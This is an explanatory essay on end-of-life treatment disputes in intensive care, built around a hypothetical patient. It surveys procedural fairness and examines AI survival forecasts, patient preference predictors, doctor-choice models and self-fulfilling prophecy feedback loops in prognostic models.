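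This gives the courts the narrower task of finding out what the patient wanted. Rachel Lambert testified that her husband had said several times that he would not want doctors to keep him alive artificially in a highly dependent state. She gave details and dates, and one of his brothers confirmed the gist of her account. Ruth has only two memories, and they suggest different wishes. When the patient's wishes are this unclear, Wilkinson and Savulescu recommend erring on the side of offering treatment that might benefit him.

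Wilkinson and Savulescu do not extend the same freedom to the use of scarce resources. If every pupil in a class cut whatever slice of cake seemed reasonable, the last pupils might get none. A society therefore has to decide together what it will pay for, and they think the Lambert debate neglected this question. Nursing home care for a patient in a vegetative state costs an estimated £90,000 to £120,000 a year in the United Kingdom. The National Health Service had recently refused to fund a cystic fibrosis drug that cost about £105,000 a year and seemed to benefit patients much more. Wilkinson and Savulescu conclude only that the public should face the choice openly, not that the service should stop paying for the nursing care.

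Wilkinson and Savulescu would let patients buy treatment that the public system won't fund. That could work for long-term nursing care, but not in Mr Doyle's unit, because even if Ruth paid the whole bill, her father would still be in the bed that the woman with pneumonia needs. For intensive care, they propose a time-limited trial, after which an independent panel of medical experts, ethicists and lay members would review the case. The panel would ask whether continuing was a fair use of the bed, and would not need Ruth to agree. Wilkinson and Savulescu think it would be unfair to ask for a family's consent if the hospital intended to stop anyway.

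Dissensus therefore answers the question Rawls's idea left open. The patient or family should choose when both options are reasonable and nobody else needs the resources. A committee has a stronger claim to decide when other patients would have to go without those resources.

### Objections to relying on procedure

Critics say that a procedure merely imposes the values of the people who run it. Prince and colleagues report the complaint that a futility committee moves the decision from one set of doctors to another. Some evidence supports this complaint. Wilkinson and Savulescu's book cites studies in which doctors' end-of-life decisions varied with their age, sex, religion and personal views, and in which doctors wanted less life-sustaining treatment than patients did. Badano adds that intuitions are hard to explain to others, so custom and vested interests can influence a decision without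 anyone noticing. The committee in Tinslee Lewis's case is open to this criticism because its chair said it had relied on its "combined wisdom".

Defenders can reply that having no procedure would be worse, since decisions would then depend on the values of whichever doctor was on duty. A hospital can also change who sits on a committee. Daniels discusses a study of two committees that set priorities for new technologies, in which the single lay member of the cardiac committee was less effective than the three on the cancer committee. Two committees are not much evidence, but the result is plausible, because one outsider among doctors may find it hard to speak up. Adding lay members would not make a committee neutral, since they have values of their own, but it could stop one profession's values from prevailing every time. Hospitals could test this by giving the same anonymous cases to committees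 with different members and counting how often the decisions differ.

A more theoretical objection is that people disagree about procedures too. Ruth may want a judge while the doctors want an ethics committee. If they need a procedure to choose between those procedures, they will need another to choose that one, and so on. Dissensus does not escape the problem, because people can disagree about which disagreements are reasonable. Wilkinson and Savulescu disagreed about this in the case of Charlie Gard, a British baby with a fatal genetic disease whose parents wanted to try an experimental treatment in 2017. Michio Hirano, an American specialist, supported the treatment for months before he examined the baby. Wilkinson thought this made Hirano's opinion unreasonable. Savulescu disagreed, because Hirano had the test results and an examination could not have changed his view. Most experts agreed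 with Wilkinson, but two prominent ethicists sided with Savulescu. Wilkinson and Savulescu concede that whether two is enough is another value judgement, and that in the end a judge has to decide.

Daniels replies that people can agree on a fair process more easily than on a principle. The Texas negotiations support him, since groups that could not agree on what futility means twice agreed on a procedure. People may find this easier because they do not know which side of a future dispute they will be on. A doctor may one day be the daughter of a patient, and would then want notice and an outside reviewer. But this reasoning fails when people can predict who will win. A devout family may expect a committee of hospital doctors to rule against it nearly every time, and would have little reason to accept that committee in advance. The objection is therefore most serious for procedures that predictably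 favour one side, though it also applies to substantive standards.

Finally, some outcomes seem wrong however people reach them. Suppose a conscious patient on a ventilator writes notes asking to live. The hospital gives her notice, a hearing, published reasons and an independent appeal, and then switches off the ventilator because the appeals body thinks disabled people's lives are worth less. Nobody should accept that decision just because the hospital followed the steps.

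Most defenders of procedure agree that some mistaken decisions are illegitimate whatever procedure produced them. Daniels and Sabin say that general requirements of justice, such as a ban on discrimination, limit what a fair process may decide. Christiano thinks a democracy loses its authority when it denies some citizens their basic rights, because it no longer treats them as equals.

This reply brings back some of the disagreement that procedures were meant to avoid, since people also dispute the limits. In Lambert's case, his parents' side could argue that stopping his feeding discriminated against a disabled man, because doctors would not have considered it if his brain injury had been less severe. Wilkinson and Savulescu answer that following a disabled person's own wishes is not discrimination. They accept that the United Nations committee might have taken a different view if France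 had stopped his treatment to save money. Limits work best when they are few and cover cases that almost everyone recognises, such as the patient writing notes.

### Conditions that most accounts share

These philosophers disagree about why a fair procedure matters, but most of what they say supports a common set of conditions:

1. People need a single decision, and they still disagree after checking the facts and trying to reach agreement.
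2. The decision-makers have authority that both sides have reason to recognise, and do not stand to gain from the result.
3. The procedure is better than chance at settling what evidence can settle, such as the prognosis and the patient's wishes.
4. The family can make its case, and receives reasons that it could accept as relevant even if it would weigh them differently.
5. Someone independent can change the decision before it becomes irreversible.
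6. The decision stays within basic limits, such as a ban on discrimination.

Estlund would put the most weight on the third condition. Waldron would be wary of the sixth if it let judges override a democratic vote about where the limits lie. Wilkinson and Savulescu would add that, unless scarce resources are at stake, the hospital should not overrule Ruth while an informed doctor with acceptable reasons is willing to take over her father's care.

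## What do AI systems contribute to decisions to stop or continue treatment?

A fair procedure should do better than chance on the questions that evidence can settle. In Mr Doyle's case, these include whether he will wake and what he would have wanted. An AI system could help a committee answer both. Researchers have also built another kind of system, which estimates what other intensive care doctors would do with a patient like him.

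### Will the patient survive?

AI models tend to forecast death in intensive care better than the older severity scores do, according to the review *Integration, challenges, and future of artificial intelligence in critical care medicine*. A recent example concerns ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Stephens, Šeman and colleagues (2026), in *ECMO PAL VV*, trained a neural network on the records of 35,182 adults who went on ECMO for failing lungs between 2017 and 2023. The model uses 24 facts about the patient from before ECMO starts, such as age, blood lactate level and hours already spent with a breathing tube, to estimate the percentage chance of leaving hospital alive.

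Stephens and colleagues then tested the model on 4,318 patients from 2024. If a forecast of 50% or more counts as a prediction of survival, the model was right for 73% of them. Two older scores were right 65% and 60% of the time, though one covers only some of the patients.

The results give less support for using the model to stop treatment. It identified only 57% of the deaths, and 37% of the patients it predicted would die left hospital alive. No sensible doctor would stop treatment at a predicted 49% chance of survival, but the model also slightly underestimated survival in the training data for patients it gave a 10% to 40% chance.

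Stephens and colleagues call the model unsuitable for decisions about an individual patient's goals of care until someone has tested it on new patients during their treatment. Doctors had left out patients they thought ECMO could not save, so its training data does not include them. The model also uses only information from before ECMO starts, whereas a decision to stop may come weeks later and depend on how the patient has responded. For now, the organisation that runs the registry is adding the model to reports that compare its roughly 660 member hospitals, so that hospitals with sicker patients do not look worse than they are.

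Few models of this kind have come any closer to use in patient care. In *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,263 studies and found 403 that tried to predict death. Only 25 of the 1,263 studies had put a system into use in a working unit, and none of those 25 predicted death. The search ended in June 2024, but the developers of a newer system that diagnoses patients and orders treatments, described in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), also tested it only on past admissions, where it could not influence anyone's care.

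A model that works in one hospital may do worse in the next, even if the patients are similar. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) reports that the pattern of measurements, as well as their values, helps to predict death, but that how much it helps depends on when staff take measurements and which ones they take. If nurses in one unit check lactate every hour only when they are worried, a model trained there may learn to associate frequent checks with danger. In a unit that checks everyone every hour, frequent checks don't indicate that a patient is at higher risk. Adapting a model to its new setting recovered part of the lost accuracy.

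If a model has partly learned how worried the staff are, a prediction that matches the view of Mr Doyle's doctors is not a fully independent second opinion in a dispute.

Ruth could get a survival estimate for her father without the hospital buying an AI system. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) shows that general-purpose AI models can estimate how long cancer patients will live, though their accuracy varied between cancers and institutions. It warns that wrong or badly explained estimates could harm patients who look them up alone. If Ruth typed her father's details into a chatbot, she could arrive at the committee with an estimate of 10% when the doctors' estimate was 2%.

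Prince and colleagues foresee such three-way disagreements and think the response should depend on how the hospital already settles disputes. A hospital that defers to medical opinion might give most weight to whichever forecaster has the better record. One that puts the patient's preferences first would use a bleak forecast only as a reason to ask the family to reconsider.

Developers must also choose which outcome to predict. The ECMO model counts a patient who leaves hospital alive as a success, even if that patient never wakes. For someone like Mr Doyle, the predicted chance of survival could be high while his chance of awareness remained at 2%. Ruth might find that forecast encouraging, but his doctors would say that it predicted the wrong outcome.

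### What would the patient have wanted?

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into the question of what the patient would decide now if he could, and the moral claim that other people should act on the answer. Preference predictors are attempts to answer the question.

The case for using AI systems in these decisions rests mainly on how often relatives are wrong about what the patient would want. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (Ahmad, 2025) reports that surrogates' accuracy rarely exceeds 68%. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) puts it only slightly above chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best. Both could be right, because relatives probably do well when nearly everyone would want the same thing and badly on close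 calls, which are the ones that end in disputes.

Hospitals are not obviously better than AI systems at matching treatment to patients' wishes. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the orders in the medical record matched what patients had said they wanted only 30.2% of the time. In interviews for *AI support for ethical decision-making around resuscitation*, staff at a university hospital said they knew too little about patients' preferences and had to decide under time pressure. Many were open to help from AI.

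The first proposed predictor relied only on a patient's general characteristics. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* credits the proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler, who suggested in 2014 that researchers survey large numbers of people about imagined illnesses and look for links between their answers and characteristics such as age, education and religion. If 80% of churchgoing men in their seventies said they would refuse a ventilator in Mr Doyle's condition, the predictor would give an 80% chance that he would refuse too.

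Critics objected that this is the wrong sort of evidence, even if accurate. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes this as a worry about autonomy, because a decision about Mr Doyle should reflect his own values, and his age is not one of them.

Earp and colleagues designed the personalised patient preference predictor, or P4, to meet this objection. It would work roughly as follows:

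1. Someone collects text that the patient wrote or that describes him, such as emails, health records and answers to questionnaires. Ideally he gave permission while he still could. Otherwise his surrogate would have to give it.
2. Developers take a general language model and train it further on this text, which is called fine-tuning. They can give the medical material more influence by running the model through it more times.
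3. Doctors or relatives ask the model which treatment he would want, how he would want others to make the decision, and how strongly he would feel about each.

The second of those answers could make the first irrelevant, if it showed that Mr Doyle would rather have Ruth decide.

### Would a model of Mr Doyle be like Mr Doyle?

One journal published fifteen responses to the proposal. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answer these and others in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*.

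Several critics doubt that people's online writing is authentic, since many people post only the version of their lives that they want others to see. Mr Doyle may have sounded more devout in messages to his parish than he was. Earp and colleagues reply that developers could rely on interviews and questionnaires instead, that some people are more candid online than in person, and that people also try to look good when they plan their care in advance. The last point is fair, but a living will still has the advantage that its writer, unlike someone joking about nursing homes, knows that doctors may act on it.

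People also change their minds. Ahmad warns of a "frozen self" error, in which a system presents outdated values as current ones, and recommends dating each piece of evidence and updating it as the illness progresses. Earp and colleagues point out that a model could include text from the patient's last few weeks, while an advance directive may be many years old. Neither suggestion helps if the illness itself would have changed Mr Doyle's mind, because he has written nothing since his heart stopped.

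A third worry is that the model will default to the most common opinion in its original training data and express it in the patient's style. Ruth might then believe the answer because it uses her father's turns of phrase. Earp and colleagues treat this as a technical problem that developers can test for and fix.

There is some evidence that language models struggle to learn a person's preferences from examples. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers showed language models 20 of a person's choices about which patient should receive a kidney and asked them to predict that person's other choices. The examples produced little or no systematic improvement in the predictions. A small conventional model fitted to the same 20 choices was right about 82% of the time, or 76% when people could also say they were undecided, so the examples contained enough information but the language models failed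 to use it. The researchers put the examples in the prompt and did not fine-tune the models, so a fine-tuned P4 might do better, as might newer models.

A group that included two of the P4's critics, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, built the first working predictor that uses machine learning. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used data that health records are likely to contain, and a third used richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted the participants' answers more accurately than their partners did, with an accuracy of up to 70.6%.

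That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many people wanted resuscitation. If 65% did, a program that always answered "yes" would be right 65% of the time. The program's higher accuracy than the partners' is more informative, because both answered the same question about the same people. But that question was about resuscitation, which is a simpler choice than whether to spend months on a ventilator with a 2% chance of waking.

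The National University of Singapore is developing a P4 that learns from a person's answers to a series of scenarios. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports that an early prototype agreed with participants 86.7% of the time. This is promising, though agreement would mean less if participants saw the system's suggestion before answering.

All these tests use people who can still speak, because nobody can check a prediction about Mr Doyle. If the hospital stops treatment, he will die without confirming or denying it. Even if he woke, his answer might differ from the one he would have given before he fell ill, as Earp and colleagues note. So accuracy in these tests means agreement with what people say about an illness they are imagining.

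### How accurate is accurate enough?

In 2024 Earp and colleagues wrote that a P4 would need to be only somewhat more accurate than surrogates to be useful. Some critics reply that a P4 should be clearly better than surrogates if it is used to challenge one or to settle a family quarrel.

The arithmetic supports the critics. Suppose Ruth is right 68% of the time and a predictor is right 70.6% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. The chance that it is the predictor is

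(0.706 × 0.32) / (0.706 × 0.32 + 0.294 × 0.68) ≈ 0.53.

When the predictor and a patient's surrogate disagree, the hospital would do barely better by following the predictor than by tossing a coin. If the predictor were right 87% of the time overall, it would be right in about three in four of these disagreements, which is a much better reason to give its prediction weight. A weaker predictor could still help patients who have no surrogate, as Earp and colleagues argue, or relatives who want some reassurance.

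It could also help find evidence. Earp and colleagues imagine a P4 that supports its prediction with an old email in which the patient said he would never want to live in a certain state. If a P4 produced an email like that for Mr Doyle, Ruth could look for the original, read what came before and after it, and judge how serious he was without having to trust the model's accuracy.

### Fairness between patients

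An AI system can be accurate on average but much less accurate for some groups than for others. Ahmad examines what fairness would require of AI surrogates and finds that the standard fairness tests suit them poorly. He says nobody has yet deployed these surrogates in clinical practice.

One such test is demographic parity, under which a system should recommend do-not-resuscitate orders at similar rates for different groups. In the United States, Black patients are less likely than white patients to have these orders. Mistrust or poor communication may explain part of this gap, as may patients' own preferences. A system that copied the gap could preserve the effects of poor communication, but one that removed it could override what patients want. Ahmad concludes that developers have to find out what causes a gap before deciding whether to correct it.

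Other tests compare error rates, and may treat wrongly withholding treatment and wrongly continuing it as equally bad. Ahmad considers wrongly withholding it worse, because a patient who wrongly gets a do-not-resuscitate order may die, whereas doctors and relatives can still review a decision to continue. He suggests penalising that error more heavily when training the system.

Suppose wrongly stopping is *k* times as bad as wrongly continuing, and *p* is the predicted chance that the patient would refuse treatment. Stopping does less expected harm than continuing only if (1 − *p*) × *k* is smaller than *p*, so *p* must exceed *k*/(*k* + 1). If the errors are equally bad, the system should recommend stopping once *p* passes 50%. If wrongly stopping is nine times as bad, *p* must pass 90%. No data set contains the right value of *k*. Someone who had watched a father endure months of treatment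 he would have hated might choose a much lower *k* than Ruth would.

Ahmad also wants families and clinicians to be able to challenge a recommendation and have people reconsider it. He questions whether a system should always predict a single person's preference. He thinks a system might do better to help relatives negotiate when the family expects to decide together, as in Confucian traditions.

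### What would other doctors do?

A group in Amsterdam has built a system that predicts doctors' choices. Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, invited 75 intensive care specialists and trainees (fellows) at two hospitals to take part in an experiment, and 36 completed it. Each participant chose, for 25 invented patients, whether to continue life-sustaining treatment, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it, which gave 900 decisions in total.

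The cases varied on twelve criteria. Five were the lasting impairments the patient would probably have in the heart, lungs, kidneys, nervous system and gut. The others were age, frailty, life expectancy before admission, whether the patient was deteriorating or merely not improving, the burden of suffering, the expected further stay in intensive care, and whether the patient or family would find the likely disabilities acceptable.

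The researchers fitted a multinomial logit model, a standard tool for predicting which of several options people will pick. It calculates one score for continuing, *C*, and another for a trial, *T*. Each score has the form

constant + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + *β*₁₂*x*₁₂,

where each *x* is the patient's level on one criterion (0, 1, 2 or 3) and each *β* is the weight the model gives it. Withdrawal has a score of zero. The predicted share of doctors who would continue is then

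*P*(continue) = exp(*C*) / (1 + exp(*C*) + exp(*T*)).

The odds of continuing rather than withdrawing are therefore exp(*C*). Age had four levels, 40, 55, 70 and 85, and its weight in *C* was −1.85 per level. Moving a patient from 55 to 70 therefore multiplies those odds by exp(−1.85), or about 0.16, if everything else stays the same. If doctors favoured continuing by four to one for the younger patient, the odds for the older one would be about 0.6 to one. This is an approximation, because the model gives every step in age the same effect and the researchers found signs that the effects differ.

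The weight for the patient's or family's values was −3.28, which divides the odds by about 27 if the likely disabilities would be unacceptable. Going from 40 to 85 changes the score by more (3 × 1.85 = 5.55). The expected length of stay had no significant effect, although doctors had suggested including it. Fellows gave more weight to frailty than specialists did, but the two hospitals did not differ significantly.

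A single entry can greatly change the prediction for Mr Doyle. Suppose his doctors enter that he is 70, was fit before, is not improving and is not suffering much. They expect him to spend two more months in intensive care, and then to need dialysis and tube feeding and have severe neurological disability, mild heart trouble and moderate lung trouble. If they record that these disabilities might be acceptable to him, the published weights predict that 41% of doctors would continue treatment, 37% would choose a trial and 22% would withdraw treatment. If they record that the disabilities would probably be unacceptable to him, the predictions are 5%, 19% and 76%.

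Ruth is arguing about that entry. Her two memories of her father support different answers, and the system cannot determine which answer to use. It also has no place to enter the 2% chance of waking. The doctors can enter severe disability, but that level also covers patients who are fully conscious.

### What does "9% would continue" mean?

The system displays its prediction as the percentage of colleagues who would continue treatment. In an example from Thoral et al., it predicts that 9% of intensivists would continue. Colours show which criteria push the prediction towards continuing (green) or stopping (red), and how strongly.

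The 91% figure is calculated from what 36 doctors in one Dutch city chose for other, invented patients, not from asking 100 intensivists about that patient. It also doesn't mean that 91% would withdraw, since some might prefer a trial. The model fitted the data well by the usual standard for such models, but individual choices were still hard to predict. On average (strictly, a geometric mean), the model gave a probability of about 45% to the option the doctor chose, compared with 33% for guessing among three options.

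Thoral and colleagues warn that the system may reinforce majority opinions. They hope that showing a percentage without advising doctors to follow it will partly prevent this. It might, but a tired doctor who is inclined to continue treatment may well take "9%" as advice. They also say that the system cannot show why doctors considered a criterion relevant, and that it leaves out much of what matters at the bedside, including religion, earlier family meetings and pressure on beds.

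Doctors may also be the wrong group to take a majority from. In similar experiments, members of the public were more likely than doctors to choose withdrawal, and Thoral and colleagues recommend testing the model with the public and with patients' groups. Wilkinson and Savulescu think one informed doctor's willingness to continue can be reason enough not to overrule a family. On their view, the 9% could count in Ruth's favour, because she might find a doctor who agrees with her if she looked, but a hospital that followed the majority would treat the same figure as a reason to stop.

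Four of the researchers have ties to Councyl, the company that developed the technology. One owns it, another co-founded it, and two are employees who helped analyse the results. This is a reason for independent researchers to repeat the work, which should be feasible because the group has published its data and code.

### Using the estimates in a dispute

Prince and colleagues consider how AI could help under each of the main approaches to futility, without first deciding which is right. On the qualitative approach, treatment is futile if its result isn't worth having. For this approach they suggest the P4 and software that lists where the family and the doctors agree, where they differ and where either has a fact wrong. Such a list might have shown early on whether Ruth accepts the 2%. Prince and colleagues' support for the P4 is not independent, since Earp, Wilkinson and Savulescu worked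 on both papers.

In the quantitative approach, better forecasts could help a committee tell reasonable hopes from unreasonable ones. If a profession had already agreed on a threshold, a good model would also give doctors firmer grounds for applying it, but the model could not determine what the threshold should be.

Under a rationing approach, an AI system could estimate what a treatment will cost and how likely it is to work. Prince and colleagues had found no model that does both. One of their suggestions is to rank patients separately by cost and chance of success, then multiply the two ranks. This formula isn't neutral, because it fixes how much money matters relative to success. For example, a patient who ranks first on cost and fourth on success would tie with one who ranks second on both. Ranks also don't show how large a difference is. The patient one place above Mr Doyle on success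 could have a 90% chance or a 3% chance.

Prince and colleagues discuss negotiation software for hospitals that rely on procedure. One program, Family Winner, asks divorcing couples how much they value each disputed item and then proposes a division. This approach seems harder to apply to a ventilator, which is either on or off, but Ruth and the doctors might trade concessions on the length of a trial of treatment or on whether to attempt resuscitation.

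Prince and colleagues also propose that a hospital survey its local community and use AI to compare each dispute with the results. If many people shared Ruth's view, the doctors would have more reason to treat it as reasonable. This could protect a family from a committee with unusual opinions, but it could also count against a family from a small religious minority, whose view may be rare without being unreasonable. Prince and colleagues accept that the line between reasonable and unreasonable views is difficult to draw.

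They leave the final decision to doctors or courts because each tool covers only part of what matters, and someone has to consider the rest. For example, a prediction that Mr Doyle would refuse treatment should not settle the matter alone, because people sometimes adapt to disability and a mistake would kill him. They think accuracy is necessary but not enough, though they allow that an accurate system might be worth using even if nobody can explain how it works, since doctors cannot always explain their own judgements.

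### Which part is fact?

Each kind of output contains a claim that evidence could disprove, but using the output to decide about treatment also requires choices that evidence cannot settle.

| Output | What evidence could test | What somebody has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| "He has a 3% chance of regaining awareness" | Whether about three in 100 such patients do | Which outcome to predict, and how small a chance is too small |
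| "There is a 70% chance he would refuse" | Whether such predictions match what people say they want | Whether to follow his wishes, and how sure to be before stopping |
| "9% of intensivists would continue" | Whether 9% of a wider group of doctors would | Whether doctors' opinions should count, and which doctors to ask |

The second and third outputs, that Mr Doyle would have refused and that most Dutch intensivists would stop, are factual claims about people's values. Because it is Mr Doyle's life, what he would have wanted matters to the decision in a way that the intensivists' views do not, but a percentage on a screen doesn't show this difference.

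The choices become harder to see when a hospital combines the outputs. Suppose it programs a system to recommend withdrawal when the chance of awareness is below 5%, the chance that the patient would refuse treatment is above 70% and fewer than 10% of doctors would continue. If Ruth sees only the word "withdraw", she cannot tell whether she disagrees with a forecast, a guess about what her father would want or a rule the hospital made before he arrived.

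## Can a model learn when to stop from records of patients whose treatment was stopped?

Suppose a hospital's AI system agrees with Mr Doyle's doctors that his chance of waking is 2%. The system learned from the records of earlier patients, many of whom died because doctors stopped treating them. According to *Burying our mistakes*, as many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury result from a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment.

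A forecast is a self-fulfilling prophecy when acting on it brings about the outcome it predicted. For example, doctors expect a patient to do badly, so they withdraw the ventilator, and the patient dies, which seems to confirm the forecast. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, point out that some of these patients would have done badly even with continued treatment, while others would have recovered. Nobody can tell afterwards which patients would have recovered, so even the correct forecasts are no evidence that the doctors' method works.

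Mistakes in the other direction are easy to see, because when doctors predict a recovery and the patient survives with severe brain damage, the staff and the family live with the result. Mertens and colleagues think this could gradually make doctors more pessimistic, since they often see these mistakes but never find out which patients they gave up on too early.

### A hundred similar patients

Suppose 100 patients are alike in every way that matters, and 20% of them would survive if treatment continued. Their doctors think the chances are much worse and withdraw treatment from 90 of them, who all die. Two of the other ten survive, so the hospital's records show two survivors out of 100.

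A model trained on these records will give the next such patient a 2% chance of survival. The model is well calibrated, meaning its percentages match what happens, so about two in every 100 patients with a 2% forecast survive. It will stay well calibrated on new patients as long as doctors keep withdrawing treatment from nine in ten of them. But a family deciding whether to continue treatment needs to know the chance of survival with treatment, which is 20%.

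Now suppose the hospital tells doctors to stop treatment whenever the predicted chance is below 5%. The true chance is 20%, so with a correct forecast, all 100 patients would have stayed on treatment. Instead, doctors withdraw it from all 100. As a result, 20 patients die who would have survived with treatment, up from 18 before the rule.

The hospital would probably not notice. The model predicted two survivors among 100 patients and all of them died, but this can happen by chance even when a 2% forecast is correct. If the developers retrain the model on the new records, its forecast will fall to about zero, and there will be no survivors whose records could show that this is too low.

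*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loop for ECMO. In its invented example, a model gives a 9% chance of survival to a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only above 10%, so patients like this stop receiving it and more of them die. The retrained model then predicts 0%. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital can't find out because it no longer gives these patients ECMO.

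A new tool can inherit the error before anyone uses it. Mertens and colleagues give the example of an established test of whether nerve signals reach the brain, with an estimated false-positive rate of 7.7%. When doctors withdraw treatment because of a false positive, the patient dies, and a new system that also wrongly predicted a bad outcome appears correct. Researchers can reduce a related problem by hiding the new system's results from the treating doctors, but only 9 of 73 studies in one review reported doing so.

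### How many might have recovered?

Whether doctors withdraw treatment seems to depend partly on the hospital, not only on the patient's condition and wishes. *Ethical Considerations Involving Timing of Decision to Withdraw Life-Sustaining Therapy* (Kusterbeck, 2025) reports on a study of 155,639 American patients with severe traumatic brain injury. Doctors withdrew treatment from 32,385 of them, and half of these withdrawals came within about 46 hours. The researchers trained models to predict the withdrawals, and the three best predictors were age, a score for consciousness on arrival and the hospital's overall withdrawal rate. Ayham Alkhachroum, one of the researchers, says that such models predict "what is likely to happen, not what ought to happen", so hospitals can use them to see their own habits but should not use them to guide individual decisions.

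This variation suggests that local custom affects who dies, but it does not show which hospitals have the better custom. A hospital that rarely withdraws treatment may be keeping alive people who would have refused it.

In matched studies, researchers try to estimate what would have happened if treatment had continued. They calculate each patient's propensity score, the probability that doctors would withdraw treatment from someone with that age, injury and medical history. They then pair each patient who died after withdrawal with one who had a similar score but stayed on treatment, and use the second patient's outcome as an estimate for the first.

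*Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Sanders, 2024) describes a study of this kind in traumatic brain injury. The data came from 1,392 patients at 18 American trauma centres, according to Harvard Gazette's *Brain injured patients may be taken off life support too soon* (2024). The researchers found matches for 80 of the 90 patients who had died after withdrawal. Of the 56 matched patients they could follow for six months, 31 (55%) died even though treatment had continued. More than 30% of the survivors, or about one in seven of everyone followed, became at least partly independent.

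The study provides no evidence about the ten patients without a match, who were among the oldest and most severely injured. Matching can also account only for what researchers recorded. If doctors stopped treating some patients because they noticed subtle, unrecorded signs of worse damage, those patients would have done worse than their matches even with continued treatment, and the estimate is too optimistic.

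A later study followed more than 500 patients at one Pittsburgh centre for two years. UPMC (2026), the hospital group that runs the centre, announced that more than one in three patients could have achieved partial independence if treatment had continued. It also reported that over a third of those who were fully dependent at three months were partly independent by two years. This shows that recovery can come late, but the figure leaves out everyone who died in the first three months, so a family deciding in the first week should not treat it as the patient's chance of recovery.

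There is similar evidence for cardiac arrest, which caused Mr Doyle's brain damage. NEJM Journal Watch describes a registry study that compared 459 patients whose doctors withdrew treatment within three days with 1,162 others. Of those others, 43% survived with a good neurological outcome, but many of them had been less ill to begin with. The study itself, *Early withdrawal of life support after resuscitation from cardiac arrest is common*, reports that the figure was only 21% among matched patients. The researchers estimated that 19% of the patients who died after early withdrawal would have done well.

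European guidelines now tell doctors to wait at least 72 hours before judging whether the brain will recover. Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, studied 497 patients whose doctors had waited that long. They looked for matches in South Korea and Italy, among patients at hospitals that rarely or never withdraw treatment. The results depended on how many of the guidelines' warning signs a patient had, such as severe damage on a brain scan:

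- Among patients with two or more signs, nobody recovered well, including the 202 matched patients who stayed on treatment.
- When the researchers matched patients regardless of their signs, 18% of the Korean matches and 26% of the Italian ones recovered well. At most one of the patients whose treatment doctors had withdrawn did so.

So withdrawal seems to prevent few good recoveries when the signs are clear, and many more when they are not. The study is limited, though, because it found Korean matches for 60% of the patients and Italian matches for only 33%, and the groups differed in what had caused the arrests.

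It also doesn't settle Mr Doyle's case, even if he has two signs. The researchers found no good outcomes among 202 patients, which rules out a true rate above about 1.5%, but they defined a good outcome as independence in basic daily activities. If Mr Doyle woke but needed full-time nursing, they would have counted that as a poor outcome. Between 15% and 25% of the matched patients with two or more signs survived with severe disability, and Ruth would want to know how many of them were awake.

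In Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, experts estimated the missing outcomes. Thirty-eight specialists, in groups of three or four, reviewed 1,431 deaths at a Pittsburgh hospital. Most of the deaths followed withdrawal of treatment because of a poor neurological prognosis, and the rest followed organ failure or another arrest. In 64% of cases, at least one expert thought the patient had had at least a 1% chance of waking and leaving hospital. That is a low threshold, and at 10% the figure fell to 14%. The experts did recognise patients who could recover. When the researchers included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome, the typical estimate was not pessimistic for any of them. But the experts had gained their experience in hospitals where doctors often withdraw treatment, so they may share the error they were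 trying to correct.

### An accurate model can still do harm

Even a model trained on clean data can harm patients once doctors act on it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen while the model's measured accuracy stays the same or improves. The paper measures accuracy by the AUC, or area under the curve. For a model that predicts survival, this is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

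Their example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with advanced cancer. To spare patients the side effects, it decides to treat only those with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse predicted survival, but their tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefit most.

Suppose there are 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 40 of the first group and 60 of the second live for six months. Without it, only 20 of the first group would, but still 60 of the second. A model trained on records of treated patients correctly predicts survival rates of 40% and 60%, and its AUC is 0.60. The hospital then treats only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 50%. Twenty more people die within six months, and the AUC rises to about 0.71 because the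 two groups' outcomes are now further apart.

The proof covers a simple case in which the hospital used to treat everyone or no one, the model divides patients into two groups, and the mix of patients does not change. If treatment never lowers anyone's chances and the hospital now reserves it for patients with good forecasts, the AUC cannot fall. Taking treatment away from a group harms it whenever

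*P*(survival with treatment) > *P*(survival without treatment).

Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was on the old records. Intensive care is more complicated because doctors there already withdraw treatment from only some patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave such cases to later work. Their theorem shows that the harm is possible, but not how common it is.

Calibration gives a better warning in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicted 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. But good calibration doesn't prove that a model is safe either. A second theorem shows that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then using it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment made no difference. In the example of the 100 patients, the forecast stayed close to the results because doctors were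 already withdrawing treatment from 90 of them before the model was introduced, and this caused most of the harm.

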